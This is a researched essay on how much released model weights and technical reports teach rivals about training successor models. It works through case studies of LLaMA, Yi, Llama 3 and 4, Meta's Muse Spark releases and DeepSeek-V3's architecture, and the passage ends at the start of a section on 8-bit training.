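# What releasing model weights transmits about building the next frontier model

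## What a released model contains and what it leaves out

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its architecture (the arrangement and sizes of its layers) and its weights (the billions of numbers in those layers, learned during training). Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. Since then, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have put weights online for anyone to download, as has OpenAI for some models.

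*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights and tokenizer, a full account of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. The definition does not require releasing the data or the training process. Anyone who downloads the files can use the finished model. It is much less obvious whether the files also help them build a successor, meaning a new model that surpasses the released one, and people who follow the industry closely disagree about this. The answer affects how long a leading laboratory can keep its lead and what a government could achieve by restricting releases.

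### Making a language model

To build LLaMA's training data, Meta's team took five snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, removed duplicate lines and non-English pages, and filtered out low-quality text with a small statistical model. They then trained a classifier to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites, and discarded the rest. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the resulting mixture as 67% Common Crawl, 15% from another cleaned web collection called C4, 4.5% each from GitHub code, Wikipedia and books, and small shares of scientific papers and Stack Exchange answers. The team had to choose these shares and how often to repeat each source. In the longer runs, training covered Wikipedia about two and a half times and the GitHub code less than once.

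Developers can't test such choices at full size, because each trial would take as much compute as the real run. Instead, they train small models, changing one ingredient at a time, in trials called ablations. Hugging Face, which hosts and trains open models, did this for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, or weights, trained on 11 trillion tokens. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (jianyuh, 2025), most of the ablations used a 1-billion-parameter model and 45 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each of these trials used about a seven-hundredth of the final run's compute.

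Tr runs still use a lot of compute. Dobson, in *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, puts the SmolLM3 team's experiments and debugging at over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final run used, and says the team restarted training after 1 trillion tokens. At bigger companies, the final run uses a smaller share of the compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, found in March 2026 that final training runs took only a minority of research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

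Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest single run. The model processes trillions of tokens in batches, predicting each next token. After every batch, the optimizer shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the learning rate sets the size of the shift. For the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, pretraining took about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs. A model of that size does not fit on one GPU, so cluster software must divide the work. Engineers can split the data, the stack of layers, the individual layers or the text sequence, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes the overhead of each. For example, splitting individual layers requires the GPUs to exchange results at every layer, so engineers keep those GPUs inside one machine.

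Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Some developers then add a "mid-training" stage. For Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, this included training on 100 billion more tokens, which raised the length of text the model can handle from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* lists the usual steps of post-training, which comes next, as supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

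### What the download holds

A download contains the weights, a configuration file with the sizes of the layers, the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the inference code, which runs the model. It lacks the training data and their proportions, the learning-rate schedule, the failed runs and the cluster software. It also lacks the optimizer's state. AdamW, the optimizer Meta used, keeps two running averages for every weight, and without them nobody can resume the run exactly where it stopped. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of open-weight families such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama generally withhold the exact data, their order in training and the complete training state.

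The smallest LLaMA, known as the 7B model, shows where the line falls. From the files anyone can read four numbers: a width of 4,096 (the count of numbers that represent each token inside the model), 32 layers, a feed-forward width of 11,008 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Attention uses four square matrices, and the particular feed-forward design that Meta chose, SwiGLU, uses three rectangular ones. Two short lists of scaling factors complete the layer:

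- attention: 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 67,108,864
- feed-forward: 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 = 135,266,304
- scaling factors: 2 × 4,096 = 8,192

That makes 202,383,360 parameters a layer, and 6,476,267,520 in 32 layers. The model also needs a table that turns each of the 32,000 tokens into 4,096 numbers, and another of the same size that turns its final numbers into a score for every token, which together add 262,144,000 parameters. A final list of 4,096 scaling factors brings the total to 6,738,415,616, which agrees with the 6.7 billion that Touvron and colleagues report. They set the feed-forward width at two thirds of four times the model's width, about 10,923, and round up to the next multiple of 256, which gives 11,008.

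Without the paper, the released files would still contain every figure in that sum, but not the number of training tokens. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries after a thousand training steps and after a quarter of a million, because training changes only their values. The files don't record the learning rate either. Outsiders know that the 7B model was trained on 1.0 trillion tokens at a peak learning rate of 0.0003 because Touvron and colleagues reported both figures.

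A rival who guessed the token count from published guidance would have guessed far too low. The best-known guidance at the time recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, or 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule the 7B model should have had some 135 billion tokens. Meta used over seven times as many because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger model of similar quality. A rival with only the weights could have seen that the model was good for its size and missed the main reason. Without the token count, the rival also could not have worked out the training compute, which was about 4 × 10²² operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

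| Fact about LLaMA 7B | Value | Where outsiders find it |
|---|---|---|
| Width, layers, feed-forward width | 4,096; 32; 11,008 | Weights and configuration |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 tokens | Tokenizer |
| Training tokens | 1.0 trillion | Paper |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | Paper |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | Paper |
| Data mixture | 67% Common Crawl, 15% C4, the rest smaller | Paper |

Indirect tests can sometimes recover fragments of a model's hidden training history from its weights, as researchers did with OpenAI's gpt-oss, but nobody has a general method for recovering the kind of information listed in the lower half of this table.

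### Kinds of release and kinds of use

Luo and colleagues sort models into closed, open-weight and open-recipe. An open-recipe release, such as those in the OLMo series, adds to the weights the training data or a way to rebuild it, the training code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). The open-weight category is too broad for judging what rivals learn. LLaMA came with a paper that gave its data mixture and learning rates, while other developers have published weights and said little about how they made them. It makes sense to separate weights released alone from weights released with a technical report, which describes a model's design and training.

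Technical reports also leave things out. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says published accounts "only show what worked" and omit the sudden jumps in error, the bugs and the nights of debugging. Readers learn which option the developer chose, but seldom how close the alternatives came or which of them ruined a training run, and such knowledge is a good part of what practitioners mean by know-how.

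People do four things with a released model. They deploy it on hardware they control. They fine-tune it on their own data, for example in a language the developer neglected. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that such customization typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training from scratch, and expects the difference to grow. They distill it by training a second model (the student) on its outputs. Open weights help with this because a downloaded model gives the probability it assigned to every possible next token, while a closed chat service returns only text. Finally, some people study the release to train a successor.

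A company can deploy, fine-tune and distill models well without being able to pretrain one, because all three draw on a capability that somebody else produced. A rival's strong product is therefore poor evidence that the rival has learned to pretrain a model. Distillation is the least clear case. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that it reduces the compute a laboratory needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not close it. The essay also cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a laboratory that distills will probably still have to build its own infrastructure for that.

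### Three answers

Outsiders cannot repeat a model's training run from its weights alone. *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, compares releasing weights to handing over a cake without the recipe: people can add icing but cannot change the batter. A developer who suspects that a model would be safer without Reddit data cannot check whether it was trained on any, or remove the data and retrain. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, likewise says that copying a model typically requires access to almost all of its components and development processes. These limits are weaker evidence that outsiders learn little about building a successor, because a rival who wants a better model does not need to reproduce the old one exactly and may gain a good deal from a few well-chosen facts.

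The second view is that weights released with a report teach outsiders a lot. Buck Shlegeris roughly takes this view in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* Writing as an outside safety researcher, he argues that the leading companies do not have much "secret sauce", and that outsiders can learn about many aspects of training, including reinforcement learning, from open-weight models. Data mixtures mostly stay secret, which he thinks matters little. But he is considering what a safety researcher needs to know, and a team about to spend millions on a pretraining run may care much more about the mixture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), adds that a training recipe, even a stolen one, is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

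On the third view, nobody needs to learn to build a model, because, as CSET puts it, anyone can obtain one whose weights are available without the resources to develop it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in general capability, though Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. A company that accepts this lag can wait for the next release, but it can't reach the frontier by waiting, and it depends on other developers' decisions to publish, which change. Epoch AI points to Alibaba, which has shown signs of moving toward closed models, and to Meta, whose chief executive praised open models in a July 2024 essay but which by early 2026 was wavering over whether to release its next ones.

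### Aschenbrenner's case for methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that training methods matter more than any one set of weights in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Stealing GPT-4 without the recipe, he wrote, "doesn't do that much" for the Chinese government. A model becomes outdated, but a better training method improves every later model. He was writing about espionage, but the same reasoning applies to weights that a developer releases.

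He estimated that algorithmic progress had been cutting the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. At that rate, a laboratory that kept its methods secret for two to four years would gain an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times its rivals' compute. Export controls on chips, by comparison, raised Chinese laboratories' costs perhaps threefold. In his view, open models were good in 2024 because everyone had published their methods until shortly before then. The leading companies had since stopped publishing, so he expected the next advances, in reinforcement learning and synthetic data, to stay inside those companies and open models to fall well behind.

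He made one exception, for models that can do AI research by themselves. The weights of such a model become the main target for theft, because a thief can use the model to work on the methods, and the difference between having a model and knowing how to build one starts to disappear.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against Aschenbrenner. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and splits the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: training compute, progress shared by all developers, advantages particular to one developer, and a remainder particular to each model. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the differences. The compute behind the top models grew about 5,000-fold over the period,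 while shared progress had the effect of a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The results for smaller models support Aschenbrenner more, since some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others.

The study does not quite settle the question. The developer advantage it measures combines training tricks, good data and the use of other models as teachers, and only the tricks are secrets in Aschenbrenner's sense. Its data also end in March 2025, less than a year after he made a prediction about the coming years.

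*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs at 2023 levels of compute to two changes: the move to the transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) and a revised balance between model size and data. Both changes bring larger gains when a developer has more compute, so a small laboratory that learns such a method benefits less than a large one. Both were also published, which fits Aschenbrenner's account of the past, but we can infer little from that about the methods companies now hide.

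Aschenbrenner's prediction about open models has fared worse than his account of why methods matter. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post written with substantial help from an AI model, grades the prediction as simply wrong. When a commenter objected that open models remain far behind, the post's author conceded that Aschenbrenner was right on a narrow reading, in which only the very frontier stays proprietary. The history of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, supports him only in part. He correctly named reinforcement learning as the next source of advantage, and OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, quiet for about ten months, by Shlegeris's count. But Epoch AI recounts that several other laboratories had reasoning models within months of o1's release, some trained with several times less compute.

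But a laboratory four months behind the leaders may have mastered their techniques or may have trained on their models' outputs, and we can't tell which from its benchmark scores. Shlegeris himself notes that developers probably trained open-weight models with a good deal of distillation, in which case the gap in capability understates the gap in methods.

The same three questions apply to each release from LLaMA to Kimi K3: what the developer released, what others built afterwards, and where each ingredient of those later models came from. The third is the hardest to answer, because a later model may share an ingredient with a release without having copied it from there. For example, Touvron and colleagues credit GPT-3 for the placement of LLaMA's normalization steps, Google's PaLM for its feed-forward design and GPT-Neo for its method of encoding word position. A later model with all three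 could have taken them from Meta's files, Meta's paper or the earlier work.

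## Llama: an architecture that others copied

Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week after Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023, someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, after which anyone could download them. Some groups trained Meta's weights further, while others copied only the architecture and trained it from scratch on their own data. The press often described both kinds of model as built on Llama, but only the second group had to know how to pretrain a model.

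### Alpaca, Vicuna and the limits of imitation

Stanford researchers made Alpaca in March 2023 by fine-tuning the 7B LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers, which they generated with an OpenAI model. This cost less than $600. Vicuna followed within weeks, fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. Its developers estimated that it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

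In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7B and 13B LLaMA models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT output. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good or better.

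Benchmark scores looked very different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31, training on the broad dataset made both LLaMAs worse:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

The third row shows that narrow imitation can work. Training on about 6,000 examples of the right kind closed about two thirds of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT on this one test. Broad imitation did not improve scores on any benchmark the team tried, however much data they added, whereas using a larger base model steadily did.

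The imitators did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question matched in this respect 83% of the time. The crowd workers seem to have taken confident, well-organised answers for correct ones, and GPT-4, which the team also used as a judge, followed the same pattern.

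The experiment used small models, plain supervised fine-tuning and perhaps a thousandth as much text as pretraining, so it doesn't show that distillation fails in general, and later distillation from reasoning models worked much better. It does suggest that Alpaca and Vicuna got their knowledge from Meta's pretraining and their style of answering from OpenAI's outputs. Their makers had found a cheap way to turn a base model into an assistant, but to get a better base model, they would have had to wait for Meta or learn to pretrain one.

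### Yi and the models trained from scratch

The first LLaMA paper was more useful than the weights to people who wanted to pretrain their own models. Within two months, the AI cloud company Together and several academic partners had used its description of the training data to assemble RedPajama, a public dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens. Two of Gudibande's co-authors, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, then used RedPajama and Meta's architecture to train OpenLLaMA from scratch, and reported results comparable to the original LLaMA's on most tasks.

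Meta never again described its data so fully. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 for most commercial uses, with a long report that gave little detail about the sources of its data beyond "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models, quotes that passage in a defence of the Chinese company 01.AI, whose model Yi-34B had become the best-known case of copying from Llama.

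01.AI, the investor Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, was founded in June 2023 (TechNode, 2023) and released Yi-34B that November. A Hugging Face user, ehartford, pointed out that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture except for the names of two tensors (the arrays that hold the weights), and asked 01.AI to restore the usual names so that tools written for Llama would work. Richard Lin, the company's open-source director, agreed and apologised, saying that the team had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back.

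Chinese media treated the renaming as an attempt to hide the model's origin, but the developer who had raised the matter did not. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, he said that sharing architectures is normal and that models with the same architecture may have completely different training data. In February 2024 the *New York Times* nevertheless reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology, which prompted EleutherAI's reply.

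EleutherAI argues that Meta invented none of the features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original 2017 transformer. For example, researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, had published Llama 2's method of encoding word position in 2021, and Google had published grouped-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs. 01.AI could therefore already read about every innovation in Llama 2's files. Meta withheld its dataset and training code, so 01.AI had to produce its own.

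01.AI's report, *Yi* (2024), acknowledges that the model code is based on LLaMA's implementation, but devotes far more space to data. The team started from Common Crawl and used rules about length, repeated lines and blocked words to discard pages. It then scored the rest with four trained filters, for predictability, resemblance to Wikipedia, coherence and safety. Chinese pages needed particular care because so many contained pornography or gambling. After grouping pages by meaning, removing duplicates and cutting back on advertisements, the team had 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese.

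It also built a tokenizer with 64,000 tokens, twice as many as Llama 2's, and software that moved training jobs between clouds and restarted them after failures. For post-training, its engineers wrote and checked fewer than 10,000 dialogues by hand, because they believed a small, clean set works better than a large one.

Yi-34B surpassed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a model twice its size, on some measures. It scored 76.3 against 69.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 54.3 against 64.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Training Yi-34B took about 6.3 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate, slightly less than Meta had used for the 70-billion-parameter model. These results make Yi a successor in a way that Alpaca was not, at least in general knowledge and in Chinese.

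Even the parts 01.AI built itself drew on published work. Its first cleaning step used CCNet, a public pipeline that Meta had also used for LLaMA, and it removed duplicates by following the procedure behind Falcon, another open model. The peak learning rates for the two Yi models, 0.0003 and 0.00015, match those Touvron and colleagues reported for the LLaMA models closest in size. If 01.AI borrowed these rates, it took them from a paper, not from the weights. But they are round numbers that another team could have reached independently.

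EleutherAI is persuasive about who invented what, but less persuasive that Meta's release was of little value to 01.AI. By 2023 researchers had published many modifications to the transformer, and Llama showed that one combination of them trained reliably at up to 70 billion parameters. It also came with working code and a growing set of compatible tools. 01.AI thanked the Llama community for reducing the work of building from scratch. The Yi team says it still ran extensive architecture experiments before settling on the standard design, so Llama probably saved it some months of testing and a good deal of worry, rather than giving it the ability to train a model.

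### What the Llama 3 paper disclosed

Meta published far more about its methods in July 2024, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which accompanied a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta had trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 50 times as many as the largest Llama 2. Meta's team credited the improvement mainly to better data and greater scale, and said the architecture, which rivals had been copying, had not changed much since the first LLaMA.

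The paper reports hardware failures in unusual detail. Over one 54-day stretch, the training job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops. The other 419 came about once every three hours, and the team traced some 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled nearly all of them, people had to step in significantly only three times, and the cluster still spent more than 90% of the period on useful training. Midday heat changed the cluster's speed by 1 to 2%. A company planning its first run of this size could learn from these figures what its software would have to handle, but it would still have to write that software.

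Meta also explained how it chose the model's size. The team fixed a series of compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations and, at each one, trained several models of different sizes. A small model can process many tokens within a given budget and a large one only a few. For each budget the team fitted a parabola to the errors and took its lowest point as the best compromise. It then drew a power law through those points:

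N\*(C) = A × C^α, with α = 0.53 and A = 0.29

Here C is the compute budget and N\* is the best number of training tokens. Meta calculated that the best use of its full budget was to train 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it built. But the published constants give only about 10.5 trillion tokens. To reach Meta's figure, α would have to be about 0.538, so a change of less than 0.01 in the exponent raises the answer by more than half. The constants also apply only to Meta's data, so a rival can adopt the method but has to train the small models again.

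The team forecast benchmark scores in a similar way. It first predicted how much probability the large model would assign to correct answers, then converted that into accuracy with a curve fitted partly to the older Llama 2 models. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, was only slightly too low.

Meta described in detail how it cleaned its data, down to deleting any line that occurred more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents, but it did not identify the data. The paper gives the final mixture as about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages, whereas the 2023 paper had named seven sources with the share and size of each. The four categories are too broad for anyone to build another RedPajama from them. The team also described a test for new data that takes little compute. It finished training a half-trained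 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset, and checked whether the model improved. Readers could copy the test, but Meta did not list the datasets that had passed it.

Meta used Llama 2 to help build its successor, Llama 3. The team wrote a description of good web pages, used Llama 2's chat model to label which pages met it, and trained a small, fast classifier on those labels to filter the rest. Most of the post-training examples also came from models. For each prompt, the team typically generated 10 to 30 answers with the latest version of the new model and kept the one that a separate model scored highest. Anyone who had downloaded Llama 2 could have used it to sort web pages in the same way, although Meta's licence did not allow rivals to do so. Weights can therefore help build a better model even when they reveal nothing about how their maker trained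 them.

### From a ban to a naming rule

The Llama 2 licence forbade using the model "or any output or results" to improve any other large language model. During the dispute over Yi, one commenter in Hartford's discussion argued that this ban covered 01.AI because the licence included Meta's code in the protected materials. Another replied that Hugging Face had made sure its own code for running Llama models fell outside the licence. Hartford maintained that the terms covered the weights, not an openly published architecture.

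With Llama 3, in April 2024, Meta kept the ban and also required anyone who distributed a model made with the Llama materials to begin its name with "Llama 3". Meta dropped the ban three months later, in Llama 3.1. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a clause-by-clause comparison, lists the removal among the main changes. Meta also extended the naming rule to distributed models trained on Llama's outputs, whose names must begin with "Llama" under the terms reproduced in its *Llama 3.1 8B*. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* repeats this wording.

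From July 2024, a company could train its own model on answers from the 405-billion-parameter Llama as long as it advertised the fact, including in the model's name. Companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. A firm trying to establish its own brand had reason not to call its main model Llama, so the new terms probably suited researchers and small companies better than Meta's direct competitors.

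### Zuckerberg's argument for releasing the weights

Mark Zuckerberg defended the release of Llama 3.1 in an essay published the same day. He expected AI development to remain very competitive, so he argued that releasing any one model would not give away a large advantage over the next best models available. He added that Meta, unlike the closed developers, did not depend on selling access to models.

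He was right about rivals at the frontier. Meta itself reported MMLU scores of 87.3 for the new model, 89.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 89.9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither company had much to learn from a model it had already matched. Smaller companies gained a great deal, but mostly a model to deploy and fine-tune. The step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 had taken almost 50 times the compute and more than eight times the tokens, and downloading the weights could not provide either.

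His argument applies less well to the paper than to the weights. A company that had never trained on thousands of GPUs could learn from the paper how often such a run fails, how to raise the batch size as training proceeds and how to predict the result from small models. Those lessons remain useful after the model is outdated, which is the reason Aschenbrenner gives for guarding methods more closely than weights. If the paper spared a competitor a year of trial and error, the harm to Meta would appear in the models of 2025 and 2026, not in a comparison with the next best models of July 2024.

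### Llama 4

With Llama 4, Meta could learn from other developers' designs. On 5 April 2025 it released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which had about two trillion parameters and had served as the teacher model for the other two. All three were mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Meta had avoided that design in Llama 3 to keep training stable. Since then, DeepSeek and others had published working versions, and Meta had completed a successful 405-billion-parameter run and had one of the world's largest stocks of GPUs.

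Scout and Maverick disappointed many developers who tried them, especially at coding and on long documents. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release.

Some of the disappointment came from the way Meta presented the results. Meta advertised a high rank on LMArena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, but that rank belonged to an experimental version Meta had submitted, which was tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower. LMArena said publicly that Meta's reading of its policy was not what it expected from developers. This explains why expectations were too high, but not why the models weren't better.

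Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, denied that his team had trained on test questions and attributed the uneven quality to services that had not yet set the models up properly. Faulty set-ups could well explain some poor first impressions, but not the delay to Behemoth, which nobody outside Meta was running.

SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, gave the most specific technical account in July 2025. It said Behemoth used a form of attention that divided long texts into blocks and left the model with blind spots at the boundaries. It also said that Meta changed how the model assigned tokens to experts partway through training, switched to data from its own web crawler that it had trouble cleaning, and struggled to carry research ideas from small experiments to a full run. These claims are plausible, and problems with Behemoth, the teacher model, could have held back the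 two smaller models. But they come from one outside firm, and Meta did not publish a technical report like Llama 3's to check them against.

The causes therefore remain uncertain, but it seems unlikely that Meta failed because it lacked a published design. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, Meta had trouble choosing between designs, preparing data and making changes safely in the middle of a run, all of which depend on know-how. This is a weaker test than it seems, though, because DeepSeek-V3's report appeared in the last days of December 2024, when Meta had only about three months left and could hardly have restarted a large pretraining run. DeepSeek-V2's paper, published in May 2024, did come early enough to be useful.

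### Meta's releases in 2026

By the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg had become more guarded, citing the risks of superintelligence as a reason to choose carefully what to open (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Meta's next family of models, Muse Spark, started out closed. The company released a small open model in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*), but when Muse Spark 1.3 appeared on 2 September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

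Six weeks later Meta released the weights of the previous version instead. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. By then Meta had a stronger model than either version. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) reports that the company ranked the open model below Muse Wonder, launched that same week. Releasing an older model while keeping newer ones closed gives away even less of a developer's lead than Zuckerberg's 2024 argument required.

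The licence lets many developers use Muse Spark Open for free but limits commercial use (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Meta supplied code for running the model quickly, and support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In its announcement, Meta did not disclose the training data, token count or compute. Rivals therefore received a far stronger model than Llama 3.1 to deploy and adapt, but much less information about how to train the next one.

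## DeepSeek-V3: a design that spread with its technical report

While 01.AI and many other Chinese companies adopted Llama's architecture, DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set out to replace it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker architectures and training methods doubled the requirement, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. Export controls kept DeepSeek from buying more advanced chips, so it tried to design models that needed fewer of them.

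In late December 2024, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Two parts of the architecture, latent attention and small experts, came from the previous model, DeepSeek-V2. For V3, the team added a new way of spreading work among the experts and did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

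### Latent attention

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a list of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with all the earlier keys, converts the results into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to average the earlier values. In each layer of V3, 128 units called heads do this in parallel. Earlier keys and values never change, so the software stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. With long texts and many users, this cache can fill a GPU's memory.

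Grouped-query attention, which Meta uses, shrinks the cache by having several heads share one key and one value. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values instead. If h is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents a token, each layer computes:

- c = D × h, a summary of 512 numbers called the latent
- r = rotate(R × h), 64 numbers that carry the token's position
- for each head i, the key [Kᵢ × c, r] and the value Vᵢ × c

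Training sets the matrices D, R, Kᵢ and Vᵢ. The software stores only c and r, which all the heads share, and rebuilds the rest when a head needs it. This takes some extra multiplication but much less memory. Each head's rebuilt values have 128 numbers, and so would its keys in ordinary attention, so for each token and layer the cache holds:

- ordinary attention: 2 × 128 heads × 128 = 32,768 numbers
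- latent attention: 512 + 64 = 576 numbers

Latent attention therefore stores about 57 times less than ordinary attention. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, this reduces storage from 4.0 megabytes to 70 kilobytes per token. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, it reduces storage from about 524 gigabytes to 9.2 gigabytes.

Few large models still use ordinary attention, though, so it is a weak baseline. Grouped-query attention with eight shared pairs of keys and values, a common choice, would cache 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, 3.6 times as many as latent attention. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 62 layers, uses grouped-query attention and needs about 254 kilobytes per token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs. But most of its layers attend only to recent tokens, so they can discard older entries.

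The saving doesn't seem to reduce quality. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) points out that in DeepSeek's own tests for V2, latent attention did slightly better than ordinary attention, while grouped-query attention did worse.

### Small experts and adjusted biases

In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the single feed-forward part with 257 small ones, called experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. A router gives each of the other 256 a score between 0 and 1 and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, for a total of 44 million parameters. Together the experts hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, but only 23 billion of those are used for any one token.

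Other designs use fewer, larger experts. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, uses two per token, each four times as wide as V3's. Small experts let the router mix abilities more finely, since there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose eight out of 256. DeepSeek allows somewhat fewer combinations because it limits each token to experts on four machines. The shared expert learns patterns that occur everywhere, so the others have more room to specialise. Raschka traces the idea of a shared expert to DeepSpeedMoE, published in 2022.

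Routers tend to send more tokens to some experts than to others. If a few experts get most of the tokens, the rest learn little and the GPUs that hold them sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the error that training minimises. A strong penalty makes the model worse, because training then gives up some predictive accuracy to use the experts more evenly.

DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. After every batch, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises that of each underused one by the same amount. Suppose one of the eight places is left for some token, and expert A gets it by scoring 0.700 to expert B's 0.691. If A is overloaded and B underused for the next five batches, B will lead by 0.696 to 0.695, and similar tokens will then go to B. The bias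 affects only which experts are picked, and the layer still uses the original scores to weight their outputs. DeepSeek still kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

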